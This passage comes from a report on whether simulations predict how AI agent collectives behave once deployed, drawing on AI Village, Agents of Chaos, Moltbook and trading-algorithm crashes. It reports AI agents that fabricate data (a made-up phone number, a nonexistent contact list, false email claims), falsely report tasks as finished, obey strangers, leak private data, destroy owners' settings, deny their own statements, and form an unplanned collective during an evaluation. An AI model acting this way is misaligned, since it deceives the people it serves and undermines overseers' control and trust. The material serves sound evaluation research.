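A simulated market can measure whether some agents get worse prices, but it can't show whether real customers would notice and complain. The experiment had real owners, who could judge their own results. In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

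The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, and Anthropic notes that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. The same models could produce quite different results in a market of strangers.

Single agents have also run both simulated and real businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, with the main score averaged over five runs. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs used lessons from real deployments to improve the simulation, adding adversarial suppliers and other complications. That is a good reason to trust the new version more than the old one, but it isn't a matched comparison, because improving a simulation after seeing real results doesn't test whether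 it could have predicted them.

### A study that would measure the gap

Researchers could properly compare simulated and deployed behaviour in a marketplace that opens many small, separate markets. They would choose several configurations and publish each one's simulated failure rate before any real market opened. They would then assign the configurations to real markets at random and apply the same test oracle to the simulated and deployed logs.

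Suppose they compare three designs and count price climbs. The table shows two ways the results could turn out.

| Design of the market | Simulated rate | Deployed rate, if the gap is steady | Deployed rate, if the gap is erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers see one another's prices | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Sellers see only their own sales | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Sellers can change prices once a day | 2% | 6% | 1% |

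If the gap is steady, the simulation's figures are all too low, but a safety factor of 3 corrects them. The simulation also ranks the designs correctly, so a marketplace owner who only wants to choose the safest one would not need the factor. If the gap is erratic, no single factor works, and the simulation would mislead an owner who hid sellers' prices from one another to prevent climbs.

The study could be modest in size if the failures were common. Researchers would need about 60 simulated and 60 real markets to have a four in five chance of distinguishing a 10 per cent failure rate from a 30 per cent one. They would need about 370 of each to have the same chance of distinguishing 2 per cent from 6 per cent. Failures that happen once in 10,000 markets are too rare to test this way, so the researchers would have to assume that a simulation which predicts common failures also predicts rare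 ones.

They could also find the source of the gap by adding one real element at a time. One group of markets would have simulated customers but real sellers from other companies. Another would start from the saved memories of agents that had been trading for months. A third would replay the delays and stock shortages of an actual week. If the failure rate jumped only when the real sellers joined, the firm would know that its testbed needed better counterparties and that it didn't have to change the rest.

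Even a well-run study would have a selection bias that is hard to remove. Nobody should open a real market that the simulation predicts will ruin its customers, so the deployed half of the study would contain only configurations that looked fairly safe. The study could reveal failures that the simulation missed, but not how many of the most serious failures it predicted would never have happened.

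### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, a way to learn from real conditions with fewer resources. Agents attempt a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People may help them past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a score.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 the job of writing a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent failed to find login details it already had.

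The logs included details that a pass-or-fail result would have left out. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The total cost was about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. If the test had used a simulated App Store that replied at once, it would have shown neither the cost of waiting nor how the agent reduced it.

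An open-world evaluation of the headphone market would involve giving the ten agents real stock and a small budget, letting them trade for a month, and reading everything they wrote. One such month might show that real delivery times confuse the shoppers, or that a seller invents customer reviews. Researchers could not use it to estimate how often prices climb, because they would have observed the collective only once. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations are hard to reproduce and cannot cleanly rank agents, and intend them to complement standard tests.

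Some of their advice would make a market trial more informative. They recommend stating beforehand what a success would prove, rehearsing the trial, recording every human intervention and publishing the logs. They also suggest having a second agent watch for trouble in real time, because they discovered the invented phone number only afterwards. In a market, this monitor could become part of the collective if the traders learn how it reacts.

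### Staged release

Staged release turns deployment into a series of tests, each exposing people to a little more harm than the last. Reid and colleagues propose four stages, with the earlier ones providing predictions that can be checked in the later ones. If the results of the sandboxed test and the pilot differ, the developer should find out why before going further.

The main benefit of a pilot is that mistakes cost less. Suppose prices climb in 10 per cent of deployed markets, and each climb costs six shoppers $20 apiece. A pilot of 30 markets would have about three climbs, costing shoppers $360 in total. If the firm opened 10,000 markets at once, it would see about 1,000 climbs, costing shoppers $120,000.

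A pilot can still make a system look more reliable than it is. Reid and colleagues warn that people often supervise pilots more closely than the final system, which can hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave. A developer could address this by withdrawing the extra supervision in some pilot markets before expanding, while keeping a spending limit in place.

Thirty markets of ten agents reveal little about one market of 300, since Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues both found that behaviour can change with group size. The developer therefore needs to increase both the number of markets and the size of each one in steps. Small steps are safer because a group can change suddenly, as Qi and Guan's simulated traffic did. Expanding in stages protects people only if a failure appears before the next expansion and the developer can reverse the damage. For example,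 a slow price rise that takes two months would go undetected in a one-month pilot.

### Saying when to trust a testbed

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for an account of when to trust a testbed's results. It also invites proposals for using data from real deployments to build more realistic environments and check their external validity.

Andon Labs, which Petersson co-founded, has moved from simulated vending machines to real cafes, stores and radio stations. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) shows how the operating histories of these businesses can become repeatable tests. Real histories contain awkward customers and odd coincidences that a designer would probably not think to include. But they cover only what happened after the choices actually made. If the agent under test offers a customer a lower price than the shop did that day, the record doesn't show whether the customer would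 have accepted, so the tester has to simulate the customer's response.

For the headphone market, the testbed's makers could usefully state the conditions under which its results can be trusted. They might report that it predicted the rate of price climbs to within a factor of 3 in 60 real markets, all with 8 to 15 agents, four named models and no more than 30 days of trading. They would also warn users not to rely on the results for larger markets or hostile sellers, and report how often the agents appeared to recognise the simulation. They could extend these limits whenever a pilot beyond them matched a prediction they had published in advance.

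## What agent collectives have done outside simulations

Groups of AI agents have already worked with real email accounts, computers and audiences. A tester simulating one of these groups beforehand might or might not have included the configuration that caused the trouble, depending mostly on how much of the group the tester could have known about. That ranges from nearly everything in AI Village to very little on Moltbook.

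### AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run AI Village since April 2025. Agents running on models from several developers pursue a goal, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Each has its own computer and internet access, and they coordinate in a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. It had 27 agents working eight hours a day when Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

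While the agents were planning an event, one running OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but the other agents agreed that it did, and every agent lost more than eight hours to the mistake. Testing o3 alone could have revealed that it invents resources, but not that the other agents would believe it. A simulation of the whole group could probably have revealed both, because the models and a chat were enough to produce this failure.

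Another failure depended on a reply from outside the collective. The agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated it as evidence that their tool was useful and saved a note to mention it in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Kozobarich explains that agents in the village periodically summarise their own memories, so they can keep a conclusion after losing the doubts about it. A simulated charity could send the same rejection, but the tester would have to think of including it and then run the campaign long enough for the agents to exaggerate what it meant.

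During this project and another to promote a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. A testbed would have needed email to reveal this harm, and would have overstated it by delivering every message.

Agents in a group can also persuade one another to doubt good evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, a Claude agent announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but several still doubted it, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A marketplace that relies on agents to report one another's misconduct could have the same problem.

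The village has no control group for most of these events. One exception is a contest to play the most games. Agents announced which games they were winning, and others copied them and scored higher. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it tried. In a few other experiments, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole village.

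Each model has only one continuing copy in the village, so a habit could come from the model or from that copy's memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded interface errors in its memory and then expected its next misclick to be a bug too. A copy without those memories might not have done so. The 16 goals also provide fewer than 16 independent observations, because agents carry memories from one goal to the next. The summaries on AI Digest's public timeline come from a language model and include a warning about possible mistakes, but outsiders can read the original logs.

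### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, memory that lasts between conversations, and their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven main cases and five in which attempts to cause a failure did not work. The agents obeyed strangers, revealed private information, destroyed their owners' settings, used up storage and reported tasks as finished when they were not.

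Most of these failures involved one agent and one or more people. When Shapira and colleagues discuss how agents make one another's failures worse, they draw on four of the 16 cases:

- Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other continued for at least nine days. In an earlier attempt to start such a loop, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself.
- An agent that had accepted instructions from an outsider passed them on to another agent without being asked.
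- Two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent request, but both relied on the same weak check and treated their agreement as confirmation.
- One agent taught another to download research papers. This was helpful, but bad habits could spread in the same way.

By this count, only the first two were harmful failures between agents. A third main case arguably qualifies, because an agent sent a false accusation to all its contacts, but a person posing as its owner had ordered it to. Interaction between agents also prevented harm. After one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, the second became more cautious.

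Both harmful cases involved Kimi agents, while the two Claude agents produced the joint rejection, the lesson and the warning. This doesn't show that Claude agents work together more safely, because the two models were on separate chat servers with different owners, and the researchers tried different things with them. No shared chat contained both models, so the study also provides little evidence about mixed groups.

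People initiated most of the agents' actions, so a simulation of the six agents alone would have missed almost everything. The tester would also have needed to simulate people as inventive and persistent as the 20 researchers. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attempts would have been weak evidence of safety.

Even a list of six agents and 20 people would have been incomplete. One agent posted about an incident from the study on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an agent outside the laboratory then put it on a public list of offenders. The tester could have listed Moltbook as a tool, but could not have listed the agents that would read the post.

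### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum where only agents could post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes its interactions as involving no human users. By 2 February, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Its agents made headlines around the world by discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity.

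*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) disputes this. Researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Li therefore tried to identify which accounts people were steering, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks.

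The method relies on OpenClaw, the open-source software that runs the agents. It wakes an agent at set intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, while a person's prompts would break the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

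An account counted as autonomous if its CoV was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous, 54.8 per cent counted as human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too little.

This measure probably exaggerates human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random a quarter of the time has a CoV of about 0.87, so it counts as unclear even if nobody prompts it. A security breach also shut the forum for about 44 hours. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except for one 48-hour gap would have a CoV of about 1.6 over ten gaps, well into the human-influenced range, unless the calculation left out the shutdown. The measure can also err in the other direction. Accounts that Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, while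 an agent that posts every four hours makes six, so some of those accounts may have been simple scripts.

Li checked the classification against the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a rise in accounts with regular timing after the restart to autonomous agents returning first. Nobody has a set of accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to test the classification against.

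Li traced six viral themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence because timing could classify only four of the first authors, and four accounts picked at random from the classifiable ones would have about an even chance of including no autonomous account. Other evidence is more informative. Moltbook's instructions to its agents included the phrase "my human". Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43 per cent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards, which is consistent with their needing people to sustain them. The famous posts are therefore poor evidence that agents form religions or turn against people by themselves, though Li hasn't shown that people wrote them.

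The comments showed the clearest sign of manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of an early set of about 400,000 comments, nearly all on one day. When these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Those comments came from one coordinated campaign, but a researcher could have mistaken them for the views of thousands of agents.

### Which patterns survived

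The best-supported finding is that Moltbook's agents rarely held conversations. Li found that only about 1 per cent of the links between commenters and authors were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks. The large number of comments from four accounts may have lowered that figure, but *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found less mutual exchange than in human networks, and *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents hardly ever argued.

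Researchers agree less about how to interpret this. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) emphasises that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts connected the agents, but suggests that the network may be only a thin imitation of human social life. Both descriptions can be right, because a few posts can attract most of the attention even if nobody replies to replies.

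Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, studied a larger archive, with 90,704 active agents and 2.73 million interactions over about three weeks. They treat all the accounts as autonomous. About 93.5 per cent of the agents were barely active. Of 60,045 technical discussions, only 164 had at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of activity. Yee and Koh judged 11 of the 164 successful. On average, the 164 discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations below similar threads by single agents.

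The low success rate depends heavily on how the threads were scored. A thread needed 0.5 points out of 1 to succeed, but one without code could get at most 0.3, however good its advice. Yee and Koh also acknowledge that groups may have formed around harder problems. Their result is fair evidence that agents on Moltbook seldom wrote working code together, but not that groups of agents work worse than individuals.

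They also counted 10,323 cascades, in which a phrase of two to five words appeared in posts by different agents. In one analysis, agents became more likely to adopt a phrase with each of the first few exposures, though the increase got smaller each time. In another, more exposures were associated with slower adoption. Some of these cascades may involve no copying, because agents running on the same model tend to choose the same words, and two-word phrases recur easily.

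*Form Without Function* attributes posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvotes on Moltbook to the platform's instructions to agents, because they shifted when those instructions changed. It attributes the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which stayed the same, to the models. A simulation with the right models might have predicted the flattery, but it would also have needed the instructions in force at the time to predict the amount of spam.

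Simulating thousands of OpenClaw agents might also have predicted the lack of conversation. But the simulation would have left out people posting as agents, owners promoting cryptocurrency and one operator flooding the comments, unless the tester had thought to add them. No one can now rebuild the population accurately, because the archive doesn't record which model each agent used. *Structural Divergence* recommends treating Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI, and a tester would have needed to simulate that mix.

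### A collective missing from the test plan

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents formed a collective during an evaluation in which OpenAI meant them to work separately.

A test plan can therefore leave out the fact that the agents form a collective. A plan for separate agents lists models, prompts, tools and tasks. It has no entries for mixes of agents or links between them, because the people who wrote it assumed there were none. Testers can test everything on the list and report full coverage without ever running the group. If 1,200 separate runs all pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25 per cent on how often an agent fails alone, but no bound on how often a group fails.

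Large numbers also make unplanned contact more likely. Suppose one agent in 1,000 tries to leave a message for others. A tester who runs 300 agents one at a time will probably see no attempt. With 1,200 agents running at once, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one tries. A collective can then form only if another agent finds the message and responds, and testing agents one at a time can't show whether that would happen.

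The tester should check whether the agents are really separate. The first step is to list everything that two agents could share, such as files, accounts, websites, stored memories and human users. The tester can then put a harmless, unique phrase in one agent's workspace and look for it in the others' logs. If the phrase appears there, the agents are connected, but its absence doesn't rule out a route that none of them used. It is therefore worth running some tests in which the agents can communicate, even if they are meant to be separate in deployment.

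No such check can settle the question for an agent with open internet access. The owner of one seller agent in the headphone market may test it alone and then add it to a collective of thousands by letting it join a forum. The test plan should at least list the places where the agent could meet other agents.

### From field cases back to experiments

Field observation avoids some external validity problems, because the email, the audience and the consequences are real. But it is usually a poor way to find causes. The other agents may have believed in o3's contact list because o3 was persuasive, because models tend to agree, or because nobody in the chat was responsible for checking. The event happened only once, so the village's logs can't separate these explanations.

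Not knowing how much humans were involved creates a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues knew who had prompted their agents and logged the conversations, so readers can trace many actions to a person. But on Moltbook, a post could be an agent's own choice, an owner's joke or an advertisement.

People also tend to publicise the strangest events. Li reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several viral Moltbook screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. Even the genuine posts that spread are a biased sample. Among 2.73 million interactions, something that happens once in a million will occur about three times, and those may be all that most people see. *Agents of Chaos* also leaves out some of the researchers' unsuccessful attempts, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its cases.

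AI Digest provided better evidence on deliberate deception, because it reported a rate instead of an anecdote. It reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to invent information and then did so. That figure misses any agent that lied without writing down its intention.

A testbed can then supply the missing control group. A tester could plant the false list of 93 contacts in 30 simulated villages, and in another 30 where one agent has instructions to ask for the file before anyone relies on it. If the belief spreads in most villages in the first group but few in the second, a single sceptical agent is probably enough to stop it.

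## The record of testing trading algorithms before use

Financial markets have the longest record of automated agents that firms test one at a time and then leave to interact. A trading algorithm is a program that decides the timing, price or size of an order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, writes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without such programs is now an exception. Most trading algorithms are much simpler than language-model agents, but like the sellers in the headphone market, they respond to prices that other programs help to set. Their failures are easier to study than those on Moltbook, because exchanges record every order and the account that sent it.

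### What firms have to test

Two EU regulations contain most of Europe's testing rules for trading algorithms. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers the firms that trade. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from the one it trades in. It also runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm sends orders and reads data as the exchange requires.

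Each year the firm validates all its algorithms and writes a report. It also stress-tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It needs "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Another control switches the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and the system stays off until a named employee turns it back on.

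The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets the companion rules for exchanges and other trading venues. A venue must give its members somewhere to test their algorithms against disorderly conditions. It can offer a simulator that reproduces the real market as realistically as possible, or "testing symbols", made-up securities that members can trade. Members don't have to use either, but they must certify that they have tested their algorithms and explain how. The venue has no duty to check whether the method was adequate or what the test found.

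Neither regulation requires a firm to include other firms' algorithms in its tests.

| Test | What the algorithm or system faces | Other firms' algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | The venue's order matching and data feeds | Not required |
| Test against disorderly markets | A simulator, a testing symbol or the firm's own method | Only if the simulator imitates them, or other members happen to trade the same symbol |
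| Firm's yearly stress test | Twice its own recent peak in messages and trades | Not required |
| Venue's stress test | Simulated member activity, starting at the five-year peak in messages | Their message traffic, but not their decisions |

The venue's stress test comes closest to testing the collective, but it is meant to find out when hardware, software or communications fail. A venue could pass even if prices collapsed, as long as it matched every order correctly.

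American rules put more weight on filtering orders than on testing algorithms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to limit the financial risk that this access creates. For example, their systems must reject orders that exceed preset limits on price or size. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, explains that firms periodically test these controls and that the chief executive's yearly certification is based on those tests.

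Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, contains the nearest thing to a compulsory joint test. It covers exchanges, clearing houses and other systems the market depends on. At least once a year, exchanges must have selected members connect to their backup systems and check that trading would work there. Many real firms take part at the same time, but the test is meant to prepare them for disruptions such as a flood or a power cut, so it reveals little about how their strategies would respond to one another.

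Regulators have not recently moved towards requiring joint tests. In 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most understood their obligations but had weaknesses in testing, deployment and governance. Lewis adds in *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* that testing records were inconsistent and that the review created no new rules. That year, the SEC also withdrew a proposal to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers.

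ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing lists changes after which a firm should consider retesting, including altering how an algorithm sets prices, retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed and entering a new market. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The list is not meant to be complete, but every entry concerns the firm's own algorithm or its connections. It doesn't include a rival's new algorithm, which could change prices just as much.

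### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

The two agencies traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm, an investment fund started an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

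Under such a rule, an algorithm's sales can set off more trading, which makes it sell faster. Suppose the market normally trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm sells 900 a minute and needs about 83 minutes to finish. If volume rises tenfold, it sells 9,000 a minute and needs about eight minutes. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments and try to hold very little, can raise volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period that afternoon, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund's algorithm completed the sale in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the fund had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts with methods that took account of price and time.

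*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on research by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, reports that high-frequency traders traded on the day of the crash as they had on the previous three days, with small holdings and high volume. But the balance between investors who wanted to sell and those who wanted to buy had changed. Short-term traders bought the surplus only after a huge fall in price, and longer-term buyers eventually pushed the price back up. The crash did not require the high-frequency traders to malfunction, and a test that compared each of their programs with its own normal behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

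By 2:45 pm, very few buyers remained. In Senate testimony, Duffy (2010), the chairman of the futures exchange CME, said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold only 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth roughly $60 million, in a market where more than 250 firms were active. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

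Heavy traffic alone does not explain the crash. *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, puts the day's E-mini volume at 2.6 times the average, only the fifth-highest in five years. The capacity test the EU now requires, at twice the five-year peak, would have exceeded that day's volume. The exchange would have passed, because it could still process orders while it was running out of people and programs willing to buy.

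The official explanation also has critics. CME objected that the fund had sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day which he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, and he later pleaded guilty. How much his orders mattered is still in dispute, but prosecutors considered him an important participant. The 2010 report had not mentioned his orders, even though the investigators had records of every order and months to study them. A tester who tries to list the members of an open collective in advance has much less information.

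### One server out of eight

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for the system that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but an employee copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders that reached the eighth server started the old function.

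Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg afterwards, so the eighth server kept trading. It produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Engineers trying to stop the losses removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well.

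Knight could have caught the fault in Power Peg by checking the configuration it had actually deployed, for instance by comparing the software on all eight servers. More thorough testing of the new code would not have revealed the fault, because that code worked. A limit on the firm's total position would have contained the damage even if no one knew about Power Peg. Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, and it paid $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the rule.

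### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

US government bonds trade in one of the largest and most active markets in the world. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 am, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 16 hundredths of a percentage point and then rose back. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the price had jumped suddenly and then dropped back. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 37 hundredths of a point but ended only six hundredths below where it had started.

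In a joint report published in 2015, staff from the US Treasury and four other agencies found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had started heavy trading an hour earlier, and many investors were rushing to close similar bets. As prices became more volatile, firms that normally post offers to buy and sell became more cautious. Banks tended to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, while specialist trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. Both were reasonable ways for a firm to limit its own risk, but together they left less on offer, so each large order moved the price further.

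The investigators found no broken algorithm or mistaken order that would explain the event. A firm that had tested its program beforehand and seen it reduce its offers during turbulence would probably have been pleased with the result.

### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's 2024 decision, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began to sell it in pieces over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss all of them at once.

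The algorithm followed the trader's instructions, but there was no limit that would have rejected the whole basket. A single test with an absurdly large order would have exposed this gap, and thinking of that test didn't require a model of the rest of the market.

The rest of the market also affected the damage. It was a public holiday in Britain, and fewer people than usual were trading. The same sale on a busier day would probably have moved prices less. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8 per cent, and other European indices fell too. ESMA and national regulators followed up in 2024 by examining firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had such controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

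### A false reading in August 2024

On 5 August 2024, share prices fell sharply around the world as investors closed bets funded by cheap borrowing in yen. The VIX, which measures how volatile traders expect US shares to be, is calculated from the prices dealers quote for options. It rose above 65 before the US stock market opened, a level it had otherwise reached only in severe crises, and closed below 39 the same day.

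Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, attribute much of the spike to dealers widening the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quiet hour. That raised the midpoints used to calculate the VIX, although few options had been traded. Markets have clearer signs of failure than most collectives, but even there, an automated test oracle that relied on the VIX would have recorded a far worse crisis than the one that occurred.

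### Which tests could have helped

| Event | First thing to go wrong | What one firm could have caught | What needed other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | A large sale that ignored price | The lack of a price limit | Rising volume that sped up the sale, and buyers withdrawing |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Treasury market, 2014 | No single fault found | Probably nothing | Nearly all of it |
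| Citigroup, 2022 | A mistaken order and weak limits | The error itself | The size of the fall in prices |
| VIX, August 2024 | Investors closing similar bets | Probably little | Falling prices, and dealers widening their quotes together |

Testing one firm at a time would have helped most in the Knight and Citigroup events. These were also the easiest to blame on someone, and regulators fined both firms, which may partly explain why the rules concentrate on each firm's own systems. An inspector can check whether one firm limits order size much more easily than whether a hundred firms, each with sensible limits, will all stop buying in the same minute.

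The 2010 crash is harder to classify. The fund's advisers could have tested what their algorithm did when volume rose tenfold, and they would have seen it sell ten times as fast. Selling faster was sensible if the extra volume came from new buyers, but dangerous if it came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another, because then there was no extra demand to absorb the sale.

### Rebuilding the crash in a simulator

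A firm usually tests a trading strategy by replaying past prices and orders to see how much money the strategy would have made. Balch and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* that the recorded market hardly reacts to the new strategy's orders, a weakness shared by Andon Labs' replayed shop histories. In a replay of an ordinary day, the fund's algorithm would have sold all 75,000 contracts to buyers who never withdrew.

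The alternative Balch and colleagues describe is a simulated market with background traders that respond to the price. It can show how a large order moves the market, but they acknowledge it is unclear whether the simulated market is realistic.

Paddrik and colleagues built one of the first simulations of the 2010 crash, in *An Agent Based Model of the E-Mini S&P 500 Applied to Flash Crash Analysis* (2012). Each simulated trader belongs to a class, such as high-frequency traders or long-term sellers, and places orders at random, at a speed and distance from the current price typical of its class. The researchers based the proportions of the classes on studies of the real market. On ordinary days, the simulated prices had the statistical features of real ones, including occasional large jumps and periods of high volatility. When the researchers added a large seller like the fund, the price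 crashed, which they took as support for the official explanation.

In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Gao and colleagues (2024) fitted their model to E-mini prices at millisecond scale, added an algorithm that copied the fund's rule, and simulated the day many times. The size of the crash depended on the seller's share of volume, how much the market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) were willing to hold, and how often long-term investors traded. These results are more useful than a copy of the crash because they suggest which settings an exchange could change.

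Both models were built after the crash. The researchers first matched ordinary price movements, which many different models can do. They then added the seller that investigators had already blamed, and looked for a crash they knew had happened. A model can pass this test without being right about the cause. Reproducing the crash with a large seller doesn't rule out a second cause, such as Sarao's orders.

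A stricter test would use a crash that had no part in building the model. Researchers could fit a simulator to E-mini data from before 2014, adapt it to bonds using only data from quiet days, and count how often it produces something like the 12 minutes in the Treasury market. Once a year would be too often and once in a million years too rarely, but one large event can't show whether the right figure is once in five years or once in 50. Small crashes in single shares are much more common, so they would give researchers many more observations to compare.

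Even the best of these models could draw on trading records that a tester of new agents lacks. Kirilenko and colleagues had the records of over 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash, and could sort the accounts into classes by how they traded. Nobody will have such records for the headphone market until it has been open for a while.

### Stopping trade without knowing why

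Because nobody can test for every cause, exchanges also use controls that respond to abnormal prices. A circuit breaker pauses trading when a price moves too far too fast. A price limit, or collar, rejects any order priced outside a set range. Both apply whether the trouble began with a fund, a forgotten server or a typing error.

The EU makes such controls compulsory. The European Commission's rules for trading venues require mechanisms that can halt or constrain trading to operate throughout trading hours. Venues also limit how many orders a member can send per second, block orders of unusual size and monitor trading closely enough to raise an alert within five seconds. They can suspend a member and cancel its waiting orders.

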